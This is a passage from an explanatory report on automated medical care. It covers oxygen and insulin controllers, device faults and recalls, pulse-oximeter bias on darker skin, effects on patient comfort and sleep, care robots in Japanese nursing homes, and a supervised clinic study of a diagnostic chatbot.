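The device did not use the readings from the patient's second oximeter, though a large disagreement between the two sensors might have revealed the fault.

A signal can also look good and be wrong. Fritz Stephan's *Field Safety Corrective Action for the SpO2-Controller „SPO2C“ of the ventilator SOPHIE* (2019) describes an infant ventilator that received oxygen readings from a separate monitor. The designers had given the ventilator a fallback mode, a safe state for when a device's sensor, software or effect is no longer reliable. If the sensor or the connection failed, the ventilator was supposed to switch to a preset oxygen level.

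In this case the monitor kept sending the same low saturation and the same pulse rate for an implausibly long time. The controller received valid numbers, so the fallback mode did not start. The controller raised the oxygen step by step and, because the frozen reading could not improve, stopped only at the upper limit that staff had set. Fritz Stephan does not report what happened to the patient.

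The company wrote new software that treats readings that stay unchanged for a long time as a communication error and switches to the preset level. Until hospitals installed it, staff could limit the damage by setting a lower maximum.

### Pulse oximeters on darker skin

An oximeter can also have a smaller error that lasts as long as the patient wears the device. The oximeter shines red and infrared light through the finger and measures how much the transmission of each changes with the pulse. Blood with little oxygen absorbs more red light, so the ratio of the red change to the infrared change rises as oxygen falls. The oximeter converts that ratio into an oxygen saturation reading with a formula that the manufacturer fitted to blood tests from volunteers.

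*Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026) explains how skin pigment can distort this calculation. The red light covers a band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly. Light that passes through dark skin is therefore shifted towards longer wavelengths, at which blood with and without oxygen looks more alike. This makes the ratio too low, so the formula gives a saturation that is too high. Usually, about 85% of calibration volunteers have light skin, so the formula suits them best. Calibrating mostly on people with dark skin would make the device read too low on light skin.

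*Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, an experiment on live pigs, supports this account. Pigment made the red-light signal respond less to changes in oxygen. A sleep study from Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, may reflect the same effect in people. Scoring based on oxygen readings picked up roughly 20% fewer pauses or reductions in breathing in Black participants than in white ones, according to *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026). If a sensor understates a fall in oxygen, a controller that relies on it would presumably respond late.

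The most detailed recent measurements come from 903 adults on ventilators in England. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five cheap fingertip oximeters that the health service had supplied for home use. They compared 11,018 readings with blood samples and measured skin colour with an instrument instead of relying on ethnicity. At the same true oxygen saturation, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin.

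This small difference had a large effect on missed cases. When true saturation was 92% or below, the oximeters showed more than 94% in 7.6–62.2% of readings on dark skin, depending on the model, compared with 1.2–26.9% on light skin. False alarms were less common on dark skin. All five models read too high when oxygen was low and too low when it was high, so readings on dark skin were sometimes more accurate. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a San Francisco intensive care unit, where oximeters often read below the true value but less so on darker skin.

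Martin and colleagues did not test hospital oximeters, which may be more accurate. RT Magazine describes an intensive care feasibility study in which Masimo's oximeter had no clinically significant bias and missed no cases of dangerously low oxygen. Feasibility studies are usually too small to rule out uncommon errors.

A controller that receives a reading 1.5 points too high will hold the patient's true saturation 1.5 points below the target. A nurse using the same oximeter would make the same mistake, but manual care often errs towards too much oxygen, which leaves an accidental safety margin. Benner and colleagues give a formula that makes it possible to estimate how much this margin matters:

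chance that true saturation is below 88% = 1 − Φ((reading − 88 − average error) / spread of errors)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The average error is 1.16 points for Black patients and 0.44 for white patients, with standard deviations of 4.48 and 3.80. The readings in the table are examples. The target in SAVE-O2 AI was 93%, and 97% is just above its acceptable range.

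| Oximeter reading | Chance of true saturation below 88%, Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 20% | 12% |
| 97% | 4% | 1% |

These estimates are rough because the formula assumes that errors are the same at every oxygen level, but they suggest that precise control has a drawback. The device in SAVE-O2 AI improved control mainly by removing excess oxygen, and that excess gives patients some protection when a sensor reads too high.

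SAVE-O2 AI cannot show whether this happened. The device increased the time patients spent in the target oxygen saturation range across skin tones, but the researchers measured that time with oximeters, which could have had the same bias.

The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), still a draft in April 2026, proposes stricter tests. Martin and colleagues explain that the draft calls for at least 150 participants with varied skin tones, while the current international standard requires only 10 people and does not mention skin tone. But the draft would accept a difference of 1.5 points between light and dark skin, as large as the worst Martin and colleagues found. The FDA says manufacturers who can show that an existing oximeter performs comparably across skin tones should get a decision on new labelling within 30 days.

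Voluntary recommendations have had a limited effect. The FDA advised manufacturers in 2013 to test on diverse skin tones, but Sleep Review reports that only 25% of the oximeter clearance summaries since 2016 contained any term relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Newer sensors may be better. Philips (2026) says that the accuracy of a clip sensor cleared in July differed by less than 0.5% between light and dark skin. This is less reassuring if the figure refers to the industry's usual accuracy score, because Martin and colleagues found that the score barely changes in response to differences in bias of this size.

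### Software and power faults

The four software incidents in FiO2-C caused no apparent harm. If all four occurred in the group with automatic control, the rate was about one for every 135 infants in that group. *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes* recommends testing such algorithms before hospitals use them routinely. Fritz Stephan issued its notice about the frozen signal during the trial, but the company does not link that case to the trial.

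Even without a software bug, a controller can make oxygen swing up and down if it reacts too strongly to readings that lag behind the infant's condition. Maiwald and colleagues told staff in the trial to change the settings or temporarily switch the controller off when this happened. They also warned that a controller might replace a few large swings with many small ones, which could carry risks that time in range would not reveal.

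Another Fritz Stephan notice describes a software error in the EVE ventilator's gas mixer that could give patients less oxygen than staff had set. The company said no one was harmed. A closed loop with this fault would probably compensate by raising the oxygen setting, which would protect the patient for a time but make the fault harder to notice.

Fallback modes can fail as well. RT Magazine describes a recall of the Hamilton-C6 ventilator, which could stop delivering breaths after a particular sequence of events. A caregiver presses the button for extra oxygen and disconnects the breathing tube to suction out mucus. Meanwhile, an error caused by something like a kinked sensor tube puts the ventilator into its sensor-failure mode. If the caregiver reconnects the patient while that mode is still active, the ventilator may not start again. The recall notice lists one injury and one death.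 These steps are all ordinary in intensive care, but testers would have to try them in the right order to find the fault.

Fresenius Kabi's Ivenix infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, had a battery fault. After long use on battery power, they could overstate the remaining charge and shut down without the usual warnings at 30, 15, 5 and 1 minutes. 24x7 reports two serious injuries and no deaths associated with this and another software fault.

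Staff might unplug an infusion pump that is delivering norepinephrine so they can take the patient for a scan. If the battery runs out while the display still shows plenty of charge, the pump stops and the patient's blood pressure falls within minutes. A closed-loop system could keep calculating the right dose, but the stopped pump would not deliver it. This problem is more likely in pumps that have run more on battery power, so a trial with new pumps could easily miss it.

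### When a steady reading hides an illness

The table uses invented figures to show how much warning time a closed loop could cost the surgical patient who develops pneumonia overnight.

| Time | Saturation if flow stays at 2 litres a minute | Saturation with a closed loop | Closed-loop flow, litres a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | 93% | 93% | 2 |
| 2 a.m. | 90% | 93% | 4 |
| 4 a.m. | 86% | 93% | 8 |
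| 6 a.m. | 81% | 92% | 15 |
| 7 a.m. | 78% | 86% | 15 |

An alarm set at 88% would sound before 4 a.m. with a fixed flow, but only after 6 a.m. with the closed loop, when the device has reached its maximum. The patient has much better oxygen levels in the meantime, but staff lose at least two hours in which to find and treat the pneumonia.

The rising dose is the warning sign. An alarm that sounded when the flow doubled would alert the nurse at 2 a.m., earlier than the saturation alarm under either kind of care. *Advances in respiratory support for high risk newborn infants* recommends smarter alarms that combine saturation with the amount of oxygen needed, and adds that automatic control is no substitute for watching the infant. One simple way to combine them is dividing saturation by the share of oxygen in the gas. An infant at 93% saturation on 30% oxygen scores 310, but the score falls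 to 155 if the same infant needs 60% oxygen to stay at 93%.

The same habit helps with other treatments. Rising insulin needs may be the first sign of an infection, and a rising norepinephrine dose may mean that the patient is bleeding. Sometimes the patient is no worse but isn't getting the treatment, because the oxygen tube has slipped off or the insulin tube has come out. A steadily rising dose would also have drawn attention to the frozen signal on the infant ventilator. If a glucose sensor reads too low, the clue would be that the insulin pump has delivered almost nothing for hours.

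When an oximeter reads slightly too high, both the oxygen dose and the displayed oxygen level look normal, so only a blood test or signs of distress in the patient would reveal the error.

SAVE-O2 AI provides little evidence on how often automatic oxygen delays the discovery of an illness. The hazard ratio for needing high-flow oxygen or a ventilator was 1.42 with the device, but the interval was wide (0.63 to 3.17), and the trial excluded patients who seemed about to get worse.

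### Human errors and repeated faults

Staff also give wrong doses, and researchers can measure how often this happens with oxygen. German regulators treated the FiO2-C trial partly as a drug trial because oxygen is a drug. *Automated Oxygen Delivery in Neonatal Intensive Care* cites a study of infants born before 28 weeks in which manual control left their oxygen levels above the intended range for 20–73% of the time. According to *Frequency and duration of extreme hypoxemic and hyperoxemic episodes*, this happens when an infant's breathing falters and its oxygen level drops, a caregiver turns up the oxygen late, and nobody turns it down promptly once the infant recovers. Some staff also keep oxygen levels above the range on purpose to soften the next fall. In short studies, automatic control kept infants in range better than even a nurse assigned to the bedside full-time.

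Patients with sepsis also often get antibiotics late, and patients in intensive care are often turned late. These findings all concern delay and imprecision. They do not show how often a nurse gives a dangerous overdose of insulin or norepinephrine, so they cannot establish whether a pump does so less often.

Even if people and machines caused the same average number of errors, a machine's errors could be more likely to happen all at once. Suppose 10,000 patients each have a 1% chance of getting a wrong dose on a given day, and staff make their mistakes independently. About 100 patients will be affected each day, and the number will nearly always be between 70 and 130. Now suppose all 10,000 depend on one program, which has a 1% chance of failing for everyone on a given day. The average is still 100 a day, but all 10,000 patients are affected together, on about one day in 100. A hospital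 can plan for 100 errors a day, but 10,000 at once could overwhelm it.

Human error can also affect many patients at once. Staff share habits, such as leaving oxygen too high, and a short-staffed night affects every patient on the ward. Many machine faults affect only some users, like the Ivenix fault in heavily used pumps. But separate devices can depend on the same part. Maiwald and colleagues planned for all the oxygen controllers in the FiO2-C trial to use one company's oximeter technology, so a flaw in it could have affected infants on different makes of ventilator.

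A repeated fault is easier to correct once someone has found it. Fritz Stephan could fix its ventilators with one software change, whereas getting nurses to turn oxygen down sooner means changing how each of them works. Finding the fault may take a long time, though, because each user sees only one odd reading and may blame a badly placed sensor. Trials are often too small to reveal such faults. A fault that seriously harms one user in 1,000 would have only about a 14% chance of appearing among the 152 patients who used the oxygen device in SAVE-O2 AI, but it would seriously harm about 1,000 people if a million used the device.

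## Comfort, sleep and control when a device gives the treatment

Trials of automated care rarely record how the treatment felt to patients. None of the trials in Cochrane's 2026 review of turning schedules measured pain, satisfaction or quality of life. This is a large omission because turning can hurt and often wakes people several times a night.

SAVE-O2 AI, the trial of automatic oxygen on hospital wards, recorded little more about comfort. Critical Care Reviews lists one patient who came off automatic control because of anxiety and discomfort, and two with sore sinuses. Continuous monitoring also ended early for 9 of the 152 patients on the device and 3 of the 148 on manual care. Some patients may have found the equipment hard to tolerate, but a difference of six could easily be due to chance.

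Apart from work on anxiety after defibrillator shocks, most of what patients have reported concerns insulin pumps, pain relief and sleep in hospital.

### Living with an insulin pump

Most people who try an automated pump say it helped. In the dialysis trial by Boughton and colleagues, 24 participants answered questions about their 20 days on a closed loop. Twenty-two said they spent less time managing their diabetes, and 21 said they worried less about their glucose. Twelve said they slept better and two said they slept worse. But on a standard questionnaire about the burden of diabetes, their scores were no better with the closed loop (10.0 out of 100, where higher is worse) than with their usual insulin (7.5).

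Both results could be true. The burden scores were so low that they had little room to fall. People may also answer generously when the team that lent them a device asks whether they liked it. Teenagers gave similar answers in *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents*. Of those who responded, 95% would recommend the system, but their distress and fear of low glucose did not fall significantly.

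The European Association for the Study of Diabetes pooled five randomised trials, with a total of 615 adults with type 1 diabetes, for its *2026 EASD evidence-based clinical practice guideline for assessing and managing diabetes distress*. Distress was 0.15 standard deviations lower with automated insulin, and the interval ran from 0.33 lower to 0.02 higher. If scores on a 100-point questionnaire had a standard deviation of 20, the difference would be 3 points. *Transitioning to Omnipod 5®* found more favourable results, with less distress and less fear of low glucose after adults switched to the pump. That study had no comparison group, so extra attention from researchers may explain part of the change.

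People with type 2 diabetes also report mixed effects. Kitsios and Trakatelli note that in the largest trial, most questionnaire results did not differ between the groups. In Daly and colleagues' trial, participants worried more about low glucose during the closed-loop period, even though they did not have low glucose more often. They could not see their sensor readings during the comparison period, so they may have had fewer readings to worry about. In the trial of people needing residential care, 78% of patients wanted to keep the automated pump.

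Interviews pick up some of what the questionnaires miss. For *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults with Type 1 Diabetes*, Lakshman, Hartnell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 people who had spent eight weeks on a system that did not require them to announce meals. One woman felt she was "on a holiday" from diabetes. All 11 found meals less stressful, particularly in restaurants, and most said they slept better. Several had found it hard to hand over control at first, and one man carried his old pump around for a couple of weeks in case the new one failed. Most complaints were about the pump. Some people also snacked more, or struggled to go back to counting carbohydrates when the trial ended. All 11 had volunteered to test a new device, so they were probably keener on technology than most people with diabetes.

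Randomised trials have not clearly shown that automated insulin pumps improve sleep, though a benefit seems likely because the pumps control glucose particularly well at night. *Closed-Loop Therapy and Sleep in Young People Newly Diagnosed With Type 1 Diabetes* found no significant difference in sleep between closed-loop and standard care over two years in a trial of 97 young people. *Sleep Quality and Quantity in Caregivers of Children with Type 1 Diabetes* also found no significant difference for parents, who often get up at night to check a young child's glucose. That study included only 21 families, so it could have missed a worthwhile difference.

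Trials in children have rarely measured effects on daily life. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, a review of randomised trials, found only two that reported quality of life. Patients on the review team wanted trials to measure sleep, distress, burnout and whether children felt able to play sport.

Alarms may cancel out some of the relief. Everett, Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts*, surveyed 838 adults with type 1 diabetes. Alarms sounded several times a day for 49% of those with automated pumps and 32% of those with only a sensor. Pumps add extra alarms, for example when the tube is blocked. More than a third of the pump users often or always ignored their alarms, compared with a fifth of those with only a sensor.

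People with automated pumps were also more likely to overcorrect low glucose. By the time a low-glucose alarm sounds, the pump may already have cut the insulin, so the usual sugary snack can be too much. The survey cannot show that pumps cause these problems, because only 18% of the people invited replied, and those whose glucose is hardest to control may be the most likely to choose a pump.

### Pain relief at the press of a button

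In patient-controlled analgesia, patients press a button when they want pain relief, and a pump delivers a small dose of morphine or a similar drug into a vein. Staff set the dose and the lockout time, a period after each dose when the button does nothing. With a 1 mg dose and a ten-minute lockout, a patient can get at most 6 mg an hour.

The lockout gives one dose time to start working before the patient can take the next. The same delay between dose and effect makes insulin hard to control. Drowsiness is a further safeguard, because a patient who has had too much morphine usually falls asleep and stops pressing the button. This fails if a well-meaning relative presses it instead.

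No sensor can measure pain as an oximeter measures blood oxygen, so the patient's own report is the best available measure. The patient also knows things that a nurse would have to ask about, such as whether they would rather have a little pain than feel sick, or whether a physiotherapist is about to arrive.

Patients generally do better when they press a button for a dose of opioid than when a nurse injects it. *The Society for Pediatric Anesthesia recommendations for the use of opioids in children* cites a meta-analysis of 15 randomised trials with 787 adults, in which patients with the button had better pain relief and were more satisfied than those given injections into a muscle. Side effects did not differ. *Patient-controlled analgesia morphine for the management of acute pain in the emergency department* pooled trials that compared the button with morphine that staff gave into a vein.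 Satisfaction was slightly higher with the button in five trials with 1,166 patients. In three of the trials, patients with the button were about half as likely to need extra pain relief.

*Oral versus patient-controlled intravenous administration of oxycodone*, a trial of 270 women after caesarean section, is a counterexample. It reports that women who took the drug by mouth had about as little pain as those who used a pump, and were equally satisfied. The pump was better only for pain on coughing after 24 hours, and the women using it had more nausea and vomiting in the first hours.

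The button's advantage over injections may therefore come largely from sparing patients the wait for a nurse. Being in control may matter too, but these trials can't separate the two effects because they changed both at once. Patients must also be able to use the button. According to *Patient-Controlled Analgesia in ICU*, the best candidates are awake, cooperative and stable, usually after surgery, and there is little evidence for its use in other intensive care patients.

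### Leaving stable patients asleep

Hospitals wake many patients at night to measure their vital signs, including patients who are clearly recovering. Nurses in St. Louis told researchers they felt pressure to wake patients from safety culture and from the expectation to finish their tasks before the next shift, according to Axios' *How patients can get better rest in the hospital* (2024).

Najafi and colleagues tested a prompt that recommends skipping overnight checks of vital signs. *Using a Real-Time Prediction Algorithm to Improve Sleep in the Hospital*, in The Hospitalist, describes the trial, which covered 1,930 hospital stays in San Francisco in 2019. When a model predicted that a patient's vital signs would stay normal overnight, it notified the doctor, who could cancel the checks or dismiss the message.

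| Result | With the prompt | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Night-time checks per night | 0.97 | 1.41 |
| Longest gap between interruptions | 4.95 hours | 4.57 hours |
| Delirium | 11% | 13% |
| Calls to the rapid response team | 7% | 6% |
| Transfers to intensive care | 5% | 5% |

The prompt gave patients about 23 more minutes without interruption. This is only a stand-in for sleep, because nobody recorded whether patients slept during that time. The difference in delirium could easily be due to chance, and the patients' average age was 53, so most were at fairly low risk of it. Only 5% of patients returned the satisfaction survey, too few to tell whether they noticed any change.

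The safety results are encouraging but not conclusive. A rough calculation from the numbers of rapid response calls gives an interval from 13% fewer calls with the prompt to 74% more. But there were fewer cardiac arrest calls with the prompt (two) than without it (nine).

A later model could spare many more patients overnight checks. Tóth, Meytlis and colleagues (2020), in *Let Sleeping Patients Lie*, trained it on records from a large American hospital system. Nurses using it would have skipped the checks on about half of all patient-nights. It wrongly labelled 2 nights in 10,000 as stable, or about one in 80 of the nights when a patient's risk score became worrying. But the researchers tested it only on records of nights when nurses had made the usual checks. Sun and colleagues found that such checks miss most long spells of low oxygen on surgical wards, so some nights counted as stable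 may not have been.

A silent wearable monitor could in principle fill that gap. According to *Recent Evidence on Factors and Potential Interventions Affecting Patient Sleep*, patients prefer wearables to manual checks, but the devices still give too many false alarms and don't record all the measurements that hospital risk scores need.

Nurses can time checks for when patients are awake rather than cancel them. Drouot, Heraud and colleagues (2026), in *Improving sleep in ICUs through real-time sleep monitoring*, put a tablet outside each patient's room in a French intensive care unit. It used a brain activity sensor to show whether the patient was asleep, and nurses postponed anything that could wait. Patients had a median of 170 minutes of continuous sleep (in stretches of over ten minutes), compared with 80 minutes in an earlier group without the tablet. Yet the two groups rated their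 own sleep almost the same, at 57 and 59 out of 100.

The gain in measured sleep is also doubtful. Drouot and colleagues left out 14 patients who never slept for more than ten minutes at a stretch, and ten were in the group with the tablet. Leaving out more of the worst sleepers from one group makes the comparison unfair, even though the tablet could not have helped someone who never slept that long. If these patients are counted as having no continuous sleep, the median with the tablet falls to about 75 minutes, roughly the same as without it.

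Patients can also ask for fewer interruptions. Sunderrajan, Cursio and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized trial of I‐SLEEP*, gave 96 patients in Chicago a short video and a card with three questions for staff, such as whether they needed their vital signs checked overnight. Vital sign checks disturbed 63% of these patients, compared with 75% of those who received only general advice, earplugs and an eye mask. The patients given the video and card did not sleep significantly longer. Although 83% said they felt empowered to ask, only 40% asked staff any of the questions. The most common reasons for not asking were lack of opportunity and discomfort.

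Changing the ward's timetable needs no software and does not rely on patients speaking up. *Recent Evidence on Factors and Potential Interventions Affecting Patient Sleep* cites a study in which postponing vital sign checks and medication gave patients 40 more minutes of sleep. Such changes may not work on every ward. In *Dreaming of better care*, de Gans found that a package of sleep measures improved medical patients' ratings of their sleep but not those of surgical patients.

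### Noise from the machines

A device that saves a nurse's visit can still wake the patient. For *Sleep disruption due to hospital noises* (2012), Orfeu Buxton and colleagues played 14 recorded hospital sounds to a dozen healthy volunteers asleep in a laboratory. Scientific American reports that electronic sounds such as alarm beeps roused them slightly even at whisper volume. In *Environmental Factors Affecting Sleep Quality in Intensive Care Unit Patients*, a Moroccan study, the most disruptive noises came from heart monitors and infusion pumps, and patients often blamed blood pressure cuffs for disturbing their sleep too.

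In the Melbourne trial by Pu and colleagues, patients on wards that aimed to remove bed alarms entirely reported less disturbance from the alarms at night. However, the trial could not rule out an unacceptable rise in falls on those wards. The 1,319 patients who answered the questionnaire did not include people too confused to take part, who are among the most likely to have a bed alarm.

Hospitals can make alarms quieter, reduce their number or set quiet hours. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, found that the benefits of such programmes varied and that nobody knows how well they last. Sounding an alarm on the nurse's phone instead of beside the bed seems an obvious improvement, provided the nurse reliably receives it.

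### Waking someone to turn them

Exact timing conflicts with rest when patients have to be turned overnight. A patient on a two-hour schedule needs turning at 10 p.m., midnight, 2 a.m., 4 a.m. and 6 a.m., so a reminder system that follows the schedule perfectly would wake a light sleeper five times. A four-hour schedule removes the midnight and 4 a.m. turns, which leaves two four-hour stretches for sleep. *The Influence of Hospitalization and Nursing Interventions on Inpatients' Sleep Quality*, an observational study in several hospitals, linked more night-time nursing care with poorer sleep, although sicker patients need more care and may sleep badly anyway.

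The trials do not show that two-hourly turning prevents more bedsores than four-hourly turning, so patients may lose sleep for no benefit. But the longest gaps probably do the most damage, and a nurse who lets a patient sleep can easily forget to come back. A reminder could wait up to an hour if the patient is asleep, then alert the nurse to turn the patient as soon as they stir or when the hour is up. This would combine the position sensor from LS-HAPI with something like the French sleep monitor, and it would need its own trial. Patients could also be moved by small amounts more often. Cochrane found that this may reduce bedsores, but the evidence is weak, and no trial has shown that people sleep through it.

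The right schedule also depends on how much a person minds being woken. Suppose someone would accept 200 night-time wakings to avoid one bedsore. Two extra turns a night are then worthwhile only if they lower that night's risk of a bedsore by at least 2/200, or one percentage point. One night's extra turns could hardly do that for an average patient, since the risk over the whole stay in LS-HAPI was only 2.3% without reminders. Someone who dreads bedsores and would accept 2,000 wakings needs a reduction of only 0.1 points a night. That adds up to one point over ten nights, which is quite possible because the fall in LS-HAPI was larger. These numbers of wakings are invented, but setting any fixed schedule means assuming such a number without asking the patient.

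### When preventing harm is the wrong aim

Near the end of life, the best turning schedule for preventing bedsores can be wrong for the patient. For example, a woman with cancer in her spine has a few days to live. Every turn hurts, and she has told the nurses that she wants to lie facing the window and be left to sleep. Turning her at 2 a.m. would cause her pain to prevent a possible wound that she would not live long enough to suffer much from. If the nurses let her sleep, a reminder system would record the missed turn as a failure of care.

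However, moving her is sometimes kinder than leaving her alone. A painful bedsore can form quickly in someone so ill. Lying still for hours can hurt too, and Cochrane lists comfort and mental well-being among the possible benefits of a change of position. Staff on a short-staffed ward might also find it convenient to decide that a patient prefers not to be disturbed. Someone therefore has to ask her whether she wants to be moved, and ask again when her condition changes. If she can no longer answer, her earlier wishes and signs such as a grimace are the best guide.

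The target could then include her wishes. Instead of "turn every two hours", it might be "turn when she is awake and agrees, give pain relief 20 minutes before, and do not wake her between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m." The sensor could still show the nurse how long the patient had been in one position, without counting every long interval as an error.

Insulin treatment already allows some of this flexibility. The system in Lakshman and colleagues' study let users set their own glucose target from about 80 to 200 mg/dL. *Role of automated insulin delivery (AID) systems in glucose control* describes looser standards for frail people on dialysis, who need to spend only half their time between 70 and 180 mg/dL but less than 1% below 70. For someone with weeks to live, the aim could be looser still. High glucose usually takes years to damage the eyes and kidneys, so it would be enough to prevent thirst,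 ketoacidosis and dangerous lows, with as few alarms and needles as possible.

Patients may not volunteer such wishes. Most of the Chicago patients never asked a question from their cards, even after researchers encouraged them to. So a nurse setting up a device would do better to ask what the patient wants before choosing the target.

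## Touch, company and conversation with care robots and AI agents

A nurse who wakes a patient to turn them also touches them, talks to them and perhaps asks about their family. For someone with few visitors, such routine tasks may provide most of the day's company. Robots now help to lift nursing-home residents or watch over them at night, and AI agents (chatbots that carry out a task, such as taking a medical history) talk to patients before a doctor does. Patients could get more human contact or less, depending on whether the machines save staff time and how staff use it.

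### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Most of the evidence on care robots comes from Japan, which expects to be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and labor in the service sector*, describe robot use in 857 nursing homes in 2017. About a quarter had at least one robot. Monitoring robots were the most common, in 15% of homes. These were typically bed sensors or cameras that tell staff when a resident gets up or falls. Machines that help staff lift people were in 8% of homes, and machines that help residents move, wash or use the toilet were in 5%. Fewer than 3% had a robot meant for company. Findings about "care robots" in these homes therefore mostly concern sensors.

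Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2025) surveyed Japanese nursing homes in 2020 and 2022 for *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*. Homes with more robots reported fewer bedsores and used restraints, such as straps that keep a resident in bed, less often. ITIF, an American technology think tank, reports that these homes had 26% fewer bedsores and 7% fewer falls at night. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the three researchers add that these homes also had slightly more staff. Doubling the number of monitoring robots, from an average of about eight, was associated with roughly 1.2 more caregivers or nurses. But robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls.

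ITIF presents these figures as the effects of robots, but the survey can show only that robots and these results occur together. A well-run home may both buy sensors and turn its residents on time. Lee and colleagues adjusted for size, location and management practices, but a survey can easily miss other differences, such as an unusually good head nurse.

Evidence from elsewhere makes some of the links more believable than others. Reminders to turn patients reduced bedsores in LS-HAPI, so sensors could plausibly prevent some in nursing homes too. Trials have not shown that bed alarms, which do much the same job as many monitoring robots, prevent falls.

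Extra staff might also explain part of the pattern. *Nursing Home Staffing and Quality*, which covers more than 1,000 Japanese homes, found fewer bedsores in homes with more staff per resident, but no clear difference in the use of restraints. The lower use of restraints in homes with robots therefore probably has another cause. Staff may feel less need to restrain a resident if a sensor will alert them when she gets up.

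Lee and colleagues also conclude that robots free staff for "human touch" tasks. They base this on homes' reports of how much of each task robots did, which is weaker evidence than timing staff at work. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver*, a case study, comes closer to measuring contact because it tracked caregivers' eye movements to see how long they spent communicating. The same team had already found that caregivers spoke to a resident more often, and that both smiled more, after long use of lifting equipment. The paper also cites a report that about half the homes with such equipment do not seem to use it effectively.

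### What regional subsidies reveal

Homes choose whether to buy robots, but they do not choose how generously their region subsidises them. Eggleston and colleagues used this fact to estimate cause and effect. Japan's prefectures, its regional governments, usually paid half the price of a robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000). Some planned to subsidise no robots in 2017, while the most generous planned more than one per nursing home. If the prefectures were otherwise alike, any difference in staffing that follows the subsidies should come from the robots they paid for:

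effect of having robots = difference in staffing due to subsidies / difference in robot ownership due to subsidies

In an invented example, generous subsidies raise the share of homes with robots by 10 percentage points and the average number of care workers by 2.8%. Only a tenth of homes change their behaviour, so those homes must gain 28% more care workers on average.

That 28% is also the study's estimate for care workers, and its estimate for nurses is 39%. The standard errors imply ranges of about 13% to 42% for care workers and 14% to 63% for nurses. All the growth was in non-regular jobs, which are often part-time and have fewer benefits. Managers of homes with robots were also 26 percentage points less likely to say that keeping staff was a problem. A plain comparison of homes with and without robots gives much smaller differences: 4% for care workers and 7% for nurses. Eggleston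 and colleagues suggest that homes that struggle to hire may be the most likely to buy robots, which would hide the benefit in that comparison.

The larger estimates are hard to accept at face value. An average home has 42 care workers, so a 28% increase would be about 12 more people, apparently because of equipment that may have cost a few thousand dollars. The division in the formula also magnifies any error. If generous prefectures in the invented example had also done something else that raised staffing by 1%, the estimate would be 10 points too high. Eggleston and colleagues found no clear differences between prefectures with and without subsidies, and they adjusted for other subsidies aimed at recruiting workers. These checks help, but they cannot rule out unmeasured differences.

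More employees do not necessarily provide more care. A home that replaces one full-time worker with two half-time workers has more staff but the same number of working hours. The survey did not record hours, and Eggleston and colleagues accept that full-time-equivalent staffing may not have changed. An earlier version of the study, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021), estimated that robots lowered regular nurses' monthly pay by about 22%, perhaps because they worked fewer night shifts or shorter hours. Some staff may welcome such schedules, since more than 60% of non-regular caregivers in long-stay homes did not want a regular job.

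Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre announced the findings under the headline *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*. The claim about care quality goes beyond the data, because the 2017 survey hardly measured it and easier retention is only indirect evidence of it.

### A home that sent its robots back

James Wright, an anthropologist, spent seven months in a Japanese care home observing staff before, during and after trials of three robots: Hug, a lifting machine; Paro, a furry robotic seal; and Pepper, a humanoid that helped to run recreation sessions. He describes the results in an interview, AAGE's *Relatives and Robots*. The care workers rejected Hug perhaps more firmly than either of the others, although more than 80% of them reported back pain. They wanted to care with their own hands, and one said that the machine moved residents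 "like a piece of luggage".

The robots also created work for staff, who had to clean, store, update and move them, which took time away from talking to residents. According to Anne Allison's review of Wright's book, *Robots Won't Save Japan*, each trial lasted six weeks, and the home's director decided that none of the robots had saved enough labour. Some residents had welcomed them, especially Paro. The home eventually bought robotic vacuum cleaners, which took over a job the care workers did not want.

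One home cannot show how often this happens, and six weeks may be too short for staff to get past the awkward early stage. But the problem does not seem unique to this home. The review *Retaining Healthcare Workers* cites a study in which nurses who put more effort into keeping robots running also reported more time pressure and more missed care.

Wright's account and the subsidy study conflict less than they first appear to, because the homes in the study had mostly chosen sensors, which stay under a mattress or on a wall, whereas all three of Wright's robots needed someone to fetch them and stay with the resident. Opinions also differ between managers and workers. Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 managers in 2020, and 72% agreed that monitoring robots relieve workers' mental stress. In a government survey, only 42% of workers who had used the robots said that the robots did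 this. The questions were not identical, but the gap may also reflect the fact that workers have to answer the alerts and managers do not.

### AI agents that question patients

AMIE is an experimental medical chatbot from Google. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested it with 100 adults at a Boston clinic in 2025. Each patient had a typed conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about symptoms, adapted its questions to the answers, summarised the patient's account so that the patient could correct it, and listed possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. The clinic then sent the conversation to the doctor or nurse practitioner who would see the patient.

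A separate doctor watched every conversation live over a shared screen and had to stop it if anyone seemed at risk of harm, if the AI seriously distressed the patient, or if the patient asked to stop. None of the 100 chats needed stopping, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Supervisors spoke up three times: to ask more about symptoms that could have meant an emergency (the patient turned out not to have the condition), to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's mistake about the date of an operation. Because a doctor was always watching, these results do not show that AMIE would be safe for a patient chatting alone at home.

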